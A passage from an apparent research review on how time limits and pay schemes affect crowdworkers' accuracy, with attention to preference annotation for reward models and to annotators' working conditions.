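For tasks without right answers, Cheng and colleagues compared each worker's timed answers with the untimed answers the worker later gave to the same items. Workers needed 4.2 seconds to pick the emotion that best described their impression of an image and still match their untimed choice 90% of the time. They needed 2.4 seconds to name the action in an image. These times may be too short, because workers may have remembered their timed answers when they answered the items again in the same study.

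The method could be used for preference annotation, but a single curve would be misleading. The error rate on a close pair may never reach 10%, since people often change their answers on such pairs when asked again, even without time pressure. The earlier formula for a person who thinks for a fixed time gives an idea of how much the time needed depends on the pair. With k and σ both set to 1, reaching 90% accuracy takes 1.6 minutes of thought at a utility difference of 1, 6.6 minutes at 0.5, and 2.7 hours at 0.1.

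The area under the curve has the opposite problem. It reflects how much extra time reduces errors, so, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a task that stays difficult at every time limit has a small area. A company that set prices by area could therefore pay the least for the closest pairs. Separate curves for pairs of different lengths and difficulty would be more useful, but the company would first need a way to estimate difficulty.

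### Correcting the errors of very fast work

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) reversed the usual approach to quality control by making people work so fast that errors were certain, then correcting the errors statistically. Workers watched a stream of 100 images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed the spacebar whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told them in the instructions that they would miss some.

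By the time a worker presses the key, several more images have gone by. The correction works out which image the worker meant:

1. The researchers measure the delay using images with known answers. In a test with 1,000 workers, people pressed the key 378 milliseconds after the target appeared on average, with a standard deviation of 92.
2. Each worker sees the same images in a different random order.
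3. For every key press, the model spreads credit over the images that came shortly before it, according to the usual delay. With the figures above, the image that appeared 400 milliseconds earlier gets about 42% of the credit, the one at 300 milliseconds 30%, and the one at 500 milliseconds 18%.
4. The model combines the credit from all the workers. A real dog collects credit from most of them. An image that happened to follow a dog in one worker's stream will usually be nowhere near one in the next worker's.
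5. The researchers rank the images by their combined credit and accept those above a threshold. They can also give each image a head start based on a computer's guess about its contents.

Raising the threshold improves precision, the share of accepted items that are dogs, but lowers recall, the share of dogs that the method finds. The table compares self-paced work by three people with fast work by five people (two for articles).

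| Task | Seconds per item, self-paced | Seconds per item, fast | Precision, self-paced and fast | Recall, self-paced and fast | Saving in total work time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting things in images | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.96 and 0.81 | 10 times |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 0.97 and 0.84 | 10 times |
| Finding synonyms | 6.23 | 0.60 | 0.89 and 0.88 | 0.94 and 0.86 | 6 times |
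| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 | 2.00 | 0.96 and 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.81 | 11 times |

The fast method found fewer of the targets than careful work did, but was equally precise. Using ten workers for images of people on motorcycles raised recall to 0.96 but halved the speedup to about five times. Workers' answers to a workload questionnaire showed no significant difference in strain between the two methods, although those using the fast method reported slightly more time pressure.

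The correction depends on the errors having a known form and being independent. The researchers knew the form in advance because they had measured the delay. The errors are independent because each worker sees the images in a different order and so wrongly credits different ones. Random misses are not a problem either, because another worker will probably catch them.

Errors that people share are much harder to fix. Of the images that the method missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category, such as rare breeds of dog, and Krishna and colleagues warn that this could bias the dataset towards common ones. The method also did badly when workers had to react to images without a dog, because people can spot a dog at a glance but have to search the whole image to be sure that there isn't one. Recall fell to 0.31, and workers had to see each image for half a second to bring it back to 0.90.

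Whether errors are independent or shared also matters for preference annotation. In the earlier model, a hurried annotator picks the better answer 68% of the time at a utility difference of 0.5. If five such annotators make independent errors, their majority vote is right 81% of the time, about as often as one careful annotator. If they share a bias towards long answers, voting can lower accuracy. In the earlier near-tie, hurried annotators chose the better answer only 37% of the time when the bias favored the other answer. A majority of five would choose it 27% of the time, and a larger group would choose it even less often.

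Krishna and colleagues could measure their workers' delay because the images had known answers. To measure a bias towards long answers, a company would need pairs in which it knew how much better one answer was, and it rarely knows that for close pairs. Even if the errors were independent, five hurried annotators who read both answers would spend five times as long on reading as one careful annotator. Fast labeling saves so much time on images because looking at them takes almost no time.

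### How much carries over to long answers

In the image and relevance experiments, accuracy rises quickly with the first bit of extra time and then levels off, at about 1 second for dog breeds and between 4 and 10 seconds in the sorting game. Accuracy on long answers probably follows the same pattern but levels off much later.

Even relevance judging is a poor guide to that point, because people can stop reading once they see what a document is about. *Hear Me Out* (2023), a study of relevance judging by voice, cites earlier research in which people took about 10 seconds to judge a 100-word document and 25 seconds to judge a 1,000-word one. Reading 1,000 words at 250 words a minute would take four minutes. Maddalena and colleagues found no link between a document's length and the time workers spent on it.

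An annotator comparing two answers can't stop so early. Both may be on topic, and the better one may win because it has a correct calculation near the end or because the other makes a false claim in the middle. A 30-second limit, harmless in relevance judging, would let an annotator read only 125 words, less than half of the first answer. Maddalena and colleagues' workers also agreed least with the assessors on two technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning, so expert subjects may need even more time.

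Without right answers, a company also cannot see directly where errors level off, so it would have to use something like Cheng and colleagues' comparison with unhurried answers.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) comes closer to comparing long answers, because its participants had to read and weigh arguments. Crowdworkers first had 60 seconds to read the material, and then 30 seconds to answer after it disappeared. Several workers who had arguments to read as well as the text said they did not have enough time, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round.

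Accuracy rose with the longer limit, even though 60 seconds is far beyond the point where accuracy on the image tasks leveled off. The gain was largest for workers who had no arguments to read. The researchers concluded that too little reading time was probably not the main reason the arguments failed to help. However, these questions had correct answers, and the workers did not have to decide which of two complete responses they preferred.

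## Experiments that changed how crowdworkers were paid

Pay influences how long a worker chooses to spend on an item, whereas a time limit caps it. An employer can change the amount, make part of it depend on quality, or pay on a different basis, such as by the minute instead of by the finished item, and these changes affect accuracy differently. Most experiments testing them ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used tasks with right answers.

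### What crowdworkers earn

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, cite a 2018 study that found a mean wage of $3.13 an hour on Mechanical Turk and a median of $1.77. Language tasks may pay better. Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *DialCrowd 2.0*, report on 54 language tasks from August 2021 whose pay workers had reviewed. Of these, 24 paid less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and 21 paid more than $10. Workers choose which tasks to review, so the sample may not be typical.

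DialCrowd, a tool for building such tasks, suggests a price by timing several people and multiplying their average time by $15 an hour. For the long answers that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators compared, this method gives $1.75 a pair, almost three times the $0.60 in the earlier example.

Small bonuses are a strong incentive when wages are low. At the median wage, a $1 bonus equals 34 minutes of pay. It would mean little to the legal experts in *JudgmentBench*, so the results below may not apply to highly paid annotators.

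### Paying more for the same work

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) describes two experiments in which workers earned a fixed amount for each task and could do as many as they liked. Higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result.

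Mason and Watts attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by the first one we see. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less.

The earnings formula from the theory of piece rates gives another explanation. Suppose the only penalty for a wrong answer is that the employer sometimes rejects it, so each error costs the worker the fee w with probability p. The formula becomes

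R(a) = w × (1 − p × e(a)) / (T0 + D(a))

The fee multiplies the whole expression, so the boundary that maximizes earnings is the same whatever the fee. If the employer in the earlier example rejected every wrong answer, raising the piece rate from $1 to $2 would double the maximum hourly earnings to $33.32 and leave accuracy at 61%. A higher fee increases what a worker loses when an answer is rejected, but it increases what the worker loses by taking longer in the same proportion.

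This only works if another item at the new rate is waiting. Suppose instead that the worker has a single pair to judge, with a utility difference of 0.5, loses the fee if wrong, and values their time at $6 an hour. It is then worthwhile to reach 65% accuracy for a fee of $0.50 and 82% for a fee of $1.50.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay improved quality. They asked 1,000 people to do one task each, correcting an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling errors. The base pay was $0.50. Some workers learned after accepting the task that they would also receive an unconditional $1, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than those who received only the base pay (p = 0.036).

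Ho and colleagues attribute the gain to workers' fear of rejection. When they promised to pay anyone who found at least one error, workers on the base pay found 1.5 fewer errors. A flat fee therefore works partly as pay for quality, because workers do not know how much carelessness the employer will tolerate. They suggest that earlier experiments found no effect of higher pay because the tasks were easy or the instructions made the required standard clear. Another reason could be that Ho's workers had no next task to move on to. An annotation project with a long queue of pairs at one price is more like Mason and Watts's experiments, so raising the price is unlikely to make workers much more careful.

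Very high pay may even make workers hurry. One worker in Huang and colleagues' survey said that people rush through a well-paid batch to finish as many items as possible before others take them.

Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work?*, argue that higher pay improves work when workers see it as fairer. They paid 152 workers either $0.40 or $1.00 to click a moving button for two minutes and to complete a reading task that checked whether they had followed the instructions. Workers paid $1.00 rated their pay as fairer (3.59 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). Ye and colleagues report that higher pay improved clicking indirectly, through this sense of fairness.

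The evidence for this is weak, because the better-paid workers did not click more or follow instructions better overall. Ye and colleagues also asked about fairness after the tasks, with items such as whether the pay was justified by the worker's performance, so workers who knew they had done well could have agreed more readily. They also offered the two rates at different times, and a $1.00 task may attract different people from a $0.40 task.

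### Bonuses for good work

Ho and colleagues avoided this kind of self-selection in two ways. In the proofreading task, every worker saw the same description and base pay, and the researchers randomly assigned a bonus scheme only after the worker accepted. In a later experiment they wanted to vary the advertised pay, so they first paid people $0.05 to join a contact list. They then randomly divided 800 people from the list into four groups and invited each group to its own version of the task, which only that group could see.

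In the proofreading task, some workers could earn an extra $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. They found 1.3 more errors than workers without a bonus (p = 0.042), the same gain as from the unconditional $1. Only about 47% of workers earned the bonus, so average pay was $0.97, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional payment.

In the later experiment, workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. A $1 bonus for getting 80% right produced better work than either a $1.50 base payment or an unexpected, unconditional $1 on top of the base. This is stronger evidence for tying pay to quality, since workers who could earn the bonus did better than workers guaranteed the same total.

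The target also affected how hard people worked. Workers did about as well when the bonus required 25% of the errors others found as when it required 75%. Those with a target of 100% did no better than those with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" errors knew exactly when they had done enough, and they found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, although 25% of the 20 errors is also five. This fits the earlier model of bonuses based on gold questions, in which annotators reduce their effort until they are just above a known cutoff.

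### How large a bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues also compared bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 and $1.00 for the 75% target. The $0.05 bonus had little or no effect. Most of the improvement came between $0.05 and $0.50, which equalled the base pay. Doubling the bonus to $1.00 added little. They also cite an experiment with college students answering questions from IQ tests, in which a large bonus improved performance but a very small one made it worse than no bonus.

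Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that workers performed no differently with bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on a base of 1 cent per task. Some workers had to click a button more than 400 times in three minutes, and others had to find all five differences between two pictures. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have produced most of the possible gain. The study could not measure that gain because it had no group without a bonus.

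In one experiment, each worker did two tasks of the same kind, and changing the bonus between them affected performance. On the picture task, when the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, the number of differences workers found fell by 0.62 more from the first task to the second than it did for workers offered 4 cents both times. When the bonus rose from 4 cents to 32, workers improved by 0.30 more than that group. A company that cuts its rates partway through an annotation project could therefore get more careless work than if it had paid the lower rate from the start.

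These effects would probably be smaller in a typical workforce, because Yin and colleagues discarded the data of the roughly one-fifth of workers who could not correctly say whether the second bonus was higher or lower than the first. People who did not notice the change are unlikely to have reacted to it. The experiment also had only two tasks, so it cannot show how long the reaction lasts.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the size of the base pay. Kaynar and Siddiq (2022), as described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks*, asked 500 workers to find 10 spelling errors in a newspaper excerpt. Workers earned the base pay for finding at least 25% of the errors and a bonus for finding at least 75%. When the base pay was low, raising the bonus from $0.10 to $1.00 increased the share who earned it from 21% to 36%. When the base pay was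 $1.00, the share rose only from 34% to 37%. Many workers found no errors.

Workers may not respond to a bonus if they doubt they will receive it. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said the same of higher regular pay. Some added that a bonus was a real incentive only if the employer had a good reputation.

### Why extra effort has to help

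Bonuses did not improve every task that Ho and colleagues tried.

| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per extra minute | 1.3 more errors found out of 20 |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers |
| Copying handwritten text | No | No clear effect |
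| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear effect |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. Transcription was much harder, with 75.4% accuracy, but workers apparently could not understand some words however hard they tried. A bonus can improve work only on tasks where extra effort does, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. They recommend running a small trial at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better.

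The link between time and quality in the proofreading data is only a correlation, since people who are good at proofreading may also enjoy it and take longer. A trial in preference annotation should also compare different people on the same pairs, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the link.

In preference annotation, extra deliberation adds little accuracy on the closest pairs, as with accented speech, and even hurried annotators usually get obvious pairs right, as with handwriting. Bonuses should therefore improve annotators' work mainly on pairs of intermediate difficulty, which gold questions do not test.

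Ho and colleagues also mention an early experiment by Harris in which bonuses made workers judge the relevance of résumés more slowly and more accurately. Judging résumés is closer to preference annotation than finding spelling errors is, because it involves assessing a whole document.

### Bonuses without an answer key

Some schemes pay workers according to other workers' answers, so they can be used when nobody knows the correct answer. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on predicting how others would answer the same questions.

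According to the researchers' account in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without a special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes raised that average by almost half an answer. One scheme cut workers' pay when they disagreed with others. The other, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answers and a prediction of others' answers, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

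Because the comparison included 14 schemes, luck probably explains some of the best two's lead. Most of the others had little effect, and Ho and colleagues note that the quality bonuses were only $0.03 on a base of $0.30, which their results suggest is too small to matter.

Both of the successful schemes could be used for preference annotation, but they could lead careful annotators to copy the mistakes of hurried ones, a risk that is smaller in tasks with right answers. If hurried annotators tend to favor longer answers, for example, a penalty for disagreement would encourage careful annotators to favor them too. The Bayesian Truth Serum offers some protection because it rewards answers that are more common than expected, not simply common ones, but it relies on people making reasonable predictions about one another's answers.

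### Paying by the item, the minute or the batch

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, tested what happens when workers are paid by the minute instead of by the item. Their task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars by looking for dips in graphs of the stars' brightness. A dip can occur when a planet passes in front of its star. The researchers knew where some of the dips were because scientists had added simulated ones to the graphs.

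The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to three kinds of pay and adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. None of the payments depended on accuracy. In the table, precision and recall refer to the dips that workers marked, and the cost per graph can be calculated from the other figures.

| Pay | Seconds per graph | Cost per graph | Hourly earnings | Precision | Recall |
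|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents a minute | 34.7 | 4.6 cents | $4.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3.31 cents a graph | 21.4 | 3.3 cents | $5.58 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 1.97 cents a mark | 28.0 | 3.7 cents | $4.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and they were more accurate. The software recorded them as inactive for 15% of the time, compared with 10% for workers paid by the graph, so idleness explains only part of the extra time.

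The workers paid per mark found more dips than those paid per graph, but they also marked more places where there was no dip. Mao and colleagues suggest that workers paid for each dip may "see" more of them without being dishonest. A similar bias could arise in preference annotation if a company paid extra for certain choices, such as strong preferences.

Mao and colleagues also divided the graphs by difficulty. Workers paid per graph lost the most precision as the dips became harder to see, and had the lowest recall on the hardest graphs. Workers paid by the minute had the best recall on easy graphs, but volunteers and workers paid per mark did best on the hardest. The results suggest that piece rates do more harm on hard items, but they do not show that hourly pay is the best remedy.

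The size of the difference is also uncertain. In an earlier round, which had a higher rate per graph, workers paid per graph took 24.9 seconds and workers paid the same 8 cents a minute took 27.5, a gap of only 10%. Workers had been discussing that round on forums, where some said it paid unusually well. Workers paid per graph were faster in both rounds, but the researchers report accuracy only for the second.

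Paying by the minute produced better labels but cost 40% more per graph than paying by the graph. The extra money could instead buy more labels at the lower rate. That might be better if workers' mistakes were independent, but not if they all missed the same faint dips.

Workers paid per graph were nonetheless far more careful than the earnings formula predicts for people who face no penalty. They could have earned almost $24 an hour by moving on after five seconds, the minimum the software allowed, but they earned $5.58. Many workers who stopped early said they were unsure whether their work was good enough, either because they feared rejection or wanted to do a good job.

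Ikeda and Bernstein (2016), in *Pay It Backward*, compared paying workers for each task with paying them for every ten. Over twenty days, they sent 300 people in Japan short surveys about phone reception whenever their signal was poor. Each survey was worth ¥50, roughly 40 cents, and people had five minutes to respond. Those paid for each survey completed 49%, and those paid ¥500 for every ten completed 57%.

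The main outcome was the number of surveys completed, but Ikeda and Bernstein also checked quality by comparing people's descriptions of where they were with their phones' location data. Under both schemes, about 89% of descriptions were correct and people took about the same time to answer. This is weak evidence about whether batch payment would reduce hurrying in annotation, because the surveys arrived only a few times a day and finishing one quickly did not let people start another.

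Batch payment also shifts risk to workers, since someone who completed 49 surveys would be paid for only 40. In a survey after the experiment, 62% of respondents preferred to be paid for each task. Mason and Watts similarly found that paying only for completed batches produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

The best-known evidence from outside crowdsourcing comes from Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields. Mao and colleagues summarize a study by the economist Edward Lazear, who found that productivity rose 44% and workers earned more when the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates. The company also had a policy that discouraged careless work, and a badly fitted windshield is likely to lead to a complaint. The study shows that piece rates can raise output when the employer can find out about bad work. That is difficult when annotators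 compare two similar answers, because nobody complains about a careless choice.

### How to test hourly pay on close pairs

In the Planet Hunters experiment, people worked more slowly and accurately when they were paid by the minute, but the task had right answers. A test for preference annotation would have to compare piece-rate and hourly pay on pairs of known difficulty. Researchers could recruit annotators as Ho and colleagues did, by building a contact list, assigning people at random and inviting each group separately. They could then run a small trial to set the rates so that both groups earned about the same per hour. Each annotator should have a long queue of pairs, because hurrying raises piece-rate earnings only when another pair is waiting.

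All annotators should judge the same pairs, which the researchers should sort by difficulty beforehand, using repeated choices from a separate group with plenty of time. Response times and a reward model's scores would be less suitable for measuring difficulty, because haste affects response times and the model may share the annotators' biases.

Detecting an effect on the closest pairs would take far more data. The calculations below assume that hourly pay doubles the boundary from 0.75 to 1.5, as in the earlier table, and that all choices are independent. They use the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

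| Utility difference | Accuracy, piece rate | Accuracy, hourly pay | Choices needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 82% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 57% | 2,800 |

Even these figures assume that the researchers know which answer is better. A majority vote of 25 unhurried annotators would identify the better answer in only 77% of pairs with a difference of 0.1. If the researchers relied on that vote, the measured gap would shrink from 3.7 points to 2.0, and the number of choices needed would rise to about 9,500 per group. Choices by the same annotator also tend to be alike, which would raise that number further.

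Researchers could avoid part of this problem by creating pairs themselves, as Ho and colleagues did when they inserted spelling errors. They could copy a good answer, add one mistake near the end of the copy, and vary how serious the mistake is. They would then know which answer is better and could test directly whether hourly pay makes annotators more likely to read to the end. Such pairs cannot test judgments of tone or style, so the experiment would still need some ordinary pairs.

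## Timing records and working conditions in real preference annotation

Companies that buy preference annotation for their own models rarely publish how long annotators take or what they earn per comparison, so evidence about rushing comes from research appendices, press interviews and a few datasets that include response times. OpenAI's early work on training language models with human preferences provides the most detailed accounts by a developer.

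### Two early projects at OpenAI

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had freelancers read a news article or Reddit post and pick the best of four short summaries. They wanted labels on the newest version of the model, so Scale AI, the data company that checked the freelancers' work, had to return the labels very quickly. The appendix on labeling does not include the pay or the time per comparison.

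In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, by similar margins. The researchers suspected that labelers were working quickly by mainly checking for copying, which is easy to spot. Their quality checks missed this.

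But careful labelers might also have favored the copied text. Their instructions were to penalize false statements and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

Scale AI's gold questions also became easier to spot. They used text from the model as it was before this training, so they looked like ordinary items at first, but freelancers could have told the two apart as training changed the model's writing.

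For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, and sent them large batches of Reddit posts with two summaries each. They trained labelers on a shared set of examples, explained their own choices on some of those examples, and answered questions in a chat room. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post.

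Hourly pay did not remove all pressure to work quickly. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers, but they do not report the speed standard. The training data took thousands of hours of labeling, and the largest experiments used 64,000 comparisons. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, labelers spent an average of at least 1.9 minutes per comparison, including the written interpretations.

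The table compares how often people agreed about Reddit summaries in the two projects. The number in brackets is the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain, so that agreement when choosing from four summaries can be compared with agreement when choosing from two.

| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Two labelers | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |
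| A labeler and a researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

Labelers agreed with researchers far more in 2020 than in 2019. The 2020 task was probably not much easier, because researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects. The 77% comes from a subset of the data, but the estimate for the whole training set, 73%, still gives a score of 0.46. In 2019, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as we would expect if many of them used the same shortcut. But the difference is small compared with its margin of error, and in a separate task about the mood of a text, labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with one another.

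Hourly pay may have helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because the researchers also changed the training, feedback and batch size.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out labels that workers were less sure of made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not help. Discarding quick answers would probably reduce accuracy in a similar way if those answers are noisy but still better than chance. The result is weak evidence about people who click at random, because the researchers had already dismissed the worst performers.

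Their reward model still favored long summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore be more biased toward length than people are, so its length bias is weak evidence that its annotators hurried.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site, for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). These contractors had to pass a screening test, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who did not take the test, agreed 77% of the time. Screening therefore did not raise agreement, although the test also looked for other qualities, such as skill at spotting harmful outputs.

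### What companies disclose now

Large technology companies usually do not say which firms supply their annotators (Dias, 2026, *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*). SOMO, a Dutch research organization that studies multinational companies, identified at least 30 suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its researchers argue that clients affect working conditions even when they don't employ the annotators directly, because they cut costs and demand tight deadlines.

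Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, contrasts outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employ their workers, with platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier, which hires independent contractors and pays them per task. Outlier's advertisements nonetheless quote hourly rates, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), of up to $180 for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. If Outlier pays for each task, workers earn the advertised rate only when they finish in the time the company expects.

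Companies that sell annotation discuss these incentives openly, but they have a financial interest in how annotators are paid. Mercor, which recruits annotators for AI laboratories, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It argues that annotators on a piece rate rush, read the instructions carelessly and choose the shortest and easiest tasks, which leaves the client with too few hard ones. Most of the pay experiments could not have detected this choice of easier tasks, because the researchers decided which items each worker saw. Mercor also claims that many leading laboratories have adopted hourly pay. It offers no data on quality, and because it takes a fixed percentage of annotators' pay, it earns more when they work longer.

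Mercor suggests that clients can discourage hourly workers from lingering by limiting the paid time per task, though it admits that this puts people off complex tasks. Suppose an annotator earns $30 an hour with a limit of five paid minutes per comparison. If a comparison takes eight minutes, the annotator earns $2.50 for it, or $18.75 an hour. Time beyond the first five minutes is unpaid, as extra time is on a piece rate. The limit therefore mainly affects comparisons of long or closely matched answers.

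### What workers say about their time

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who work on such platforms. According to Infobae, almost all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. A designer who labeled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project ended. A few days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

In bianet's report, the freelancer whose client withheld pay for late work said the project's workforce tripled around the same time. She believed the client wanted enough people to start every task immediately. Annotators who expect tasks to run out have a reason to hurry even without a deadline, as did the crowdworkers in Huang and colleagues' survey who rushed through well-paid batches.

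The people who rate Google's models earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın perde arkasındaki emek*, a Turkish summary of the Guardian's reporting. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, employs many of them. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, had 10 minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day. The time limit per response fell from 30 minutes to 15 within six months. A piece rate cannot explain this hurry, because the raters' situation is closer to an hourly wage with a quota. Reading a 500-word response takes only about two minutes, so the shorter limit mainly reduces the time for checking facts.

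Google's raters may also lack the knowledge to judge what they read. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described new guidance under which GlobalLogic's contractors were not to skip prompts outside their expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters could still give useful feedback on things like style and format. Raters who do not understand a subject would need more time than an expert to reach the same accuracy, and if they get less time, they may be able to judge only the formatting.

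Google also told Engadget that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but together help it measure how well its systems work. If so, rating mistakes would distort its measurements more than its models' training. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that when the company cut more than 200 contractors in 2025, its spokesperson said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the contractors' working conditions.

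Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a California lawsuit over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. Infobae reports that the judge had not given final approval as of November 17, 2026. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of monitoring workers' screens and deducting hours before paying them. If the accusation is true, some of Mercor's annotators could lose money by working slowly even on hourly pay.

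These reports are evidence of time pressure but not of its effect on accuracy, because none compares labels from before and after a time limit changed. Journalists are also more likely to hear from unhappy workers, but workers for different companies independently describe the same trend towards less time per task.

### What a response time can and cannot show

Employers who want to catch rushed work often start with response times. A quick answer may only mean that the pair was easy, so discarding the quickest answers would remove many correct choices. It would also keep careless choices by people who spent a long time reading. Comparing annotators' times on the same pair accounts for how easy the pair was, but an annotator may also be quick because of expertise.

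Long recorded times are ambiguous too. For *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), crowdworkers earned $1.50 for a task that took 13.5 minutes on average, or $6.67 an hour. Annotators told the researchers that people on Amazon Mechanical Turk may keep up to 25 tasks open in browser tabs. The recorded times therefore included periods when the worker was doing something else, and true hourly pay was probably higher.

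Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that very fast and very slow judgments were both less accurate. Workers earned one cent for each judgment of whether a web page described a person, place or thing named in a news article. Accuracy was highest for judgments that took 80 seconds to 25 minutes in the United States and 80 seconds to 10 minutes in India. At 80 seconds each, a worker would earn 45 cents an hour, so many of the recorded times probably included other work.

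Venanzi and colleagues found that the relation between time spent and accuracy differed between items. They examined 13 items with at least ten judgments each. Slower workers were clearly more accurate on three of them and clearly less accurate on two, and the other eight showed no clear trend. For an easy name such as "Switzerland", the best judgments in one group took 5 to 20 seconds, far below the 80 seconds that marked good work overall, so a single cutoff for the whole job would have discarded them.

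One statistical model estimates a normal range of times for each item and gives less weight to workers who often fall outside it. Its combined labels were up to 11% more accurate than those from methods that ignore time. The model is suited to detecting workers who make no effort, but it would be less useful when most annotators hurry, because it would then treat hurried times as normal.

### Training reward models on response times

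Some researchers use response times to estimate how strongly people prefer an option. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a system that asks one person a series of questions to find the option they like best. Like Sawarni and colleagues, they estimate each utility difference, relative to the boundary, by dividing the average choice by the average decision time. They then use linear regression to combine these estimates across many pairs.

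They tested the method in simulations based on three datasets of real people's choices and response times. With the same total time for questions, the system identified the favorite option more reliably when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. Response times helped most on strong preferences, where choices alone give little information. On close pairs, they added little but didn't worsen the results. A version of the system that concentrated on close pairs did worse, partly because people take longer to answer them.

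Li and colleagues assume that the time a person needs to take in a question is the same for every pair. In their simulations, it made little difference whether the system knew that time. With long answers, reading time is much larger and varies from pair to pair. Consider the careful annotator from the earlier tables, with a boundary of 1.5, and two pairs:

| | Utility difference | Reading time | Estimate from decision time | Estimate from total time |
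|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, obvious pair | 2 | 4.8 minutes | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Short answers, harder pair | 0.75 | 2.4 minutes | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The decision times rank the two preferences correctly, but when reading time is included, the preference in the obvious pair looks slightly weaker than in the harder one. Li and colleagues also warn that times from crowdsourcing may be unreliable because workers' attention varies, and they suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable data.

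Kaufmann and colleagues rely on weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the times within a group, such as one annotator's work:

1. It sorts the annotator's comparisons from quickest to slowest.
2. It adds a dummy comparison with a utility difference of zero at the end of the list.
3. It trains the reward model to reproduce the whole ranking, so that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones and quicker choices have larger score differences.

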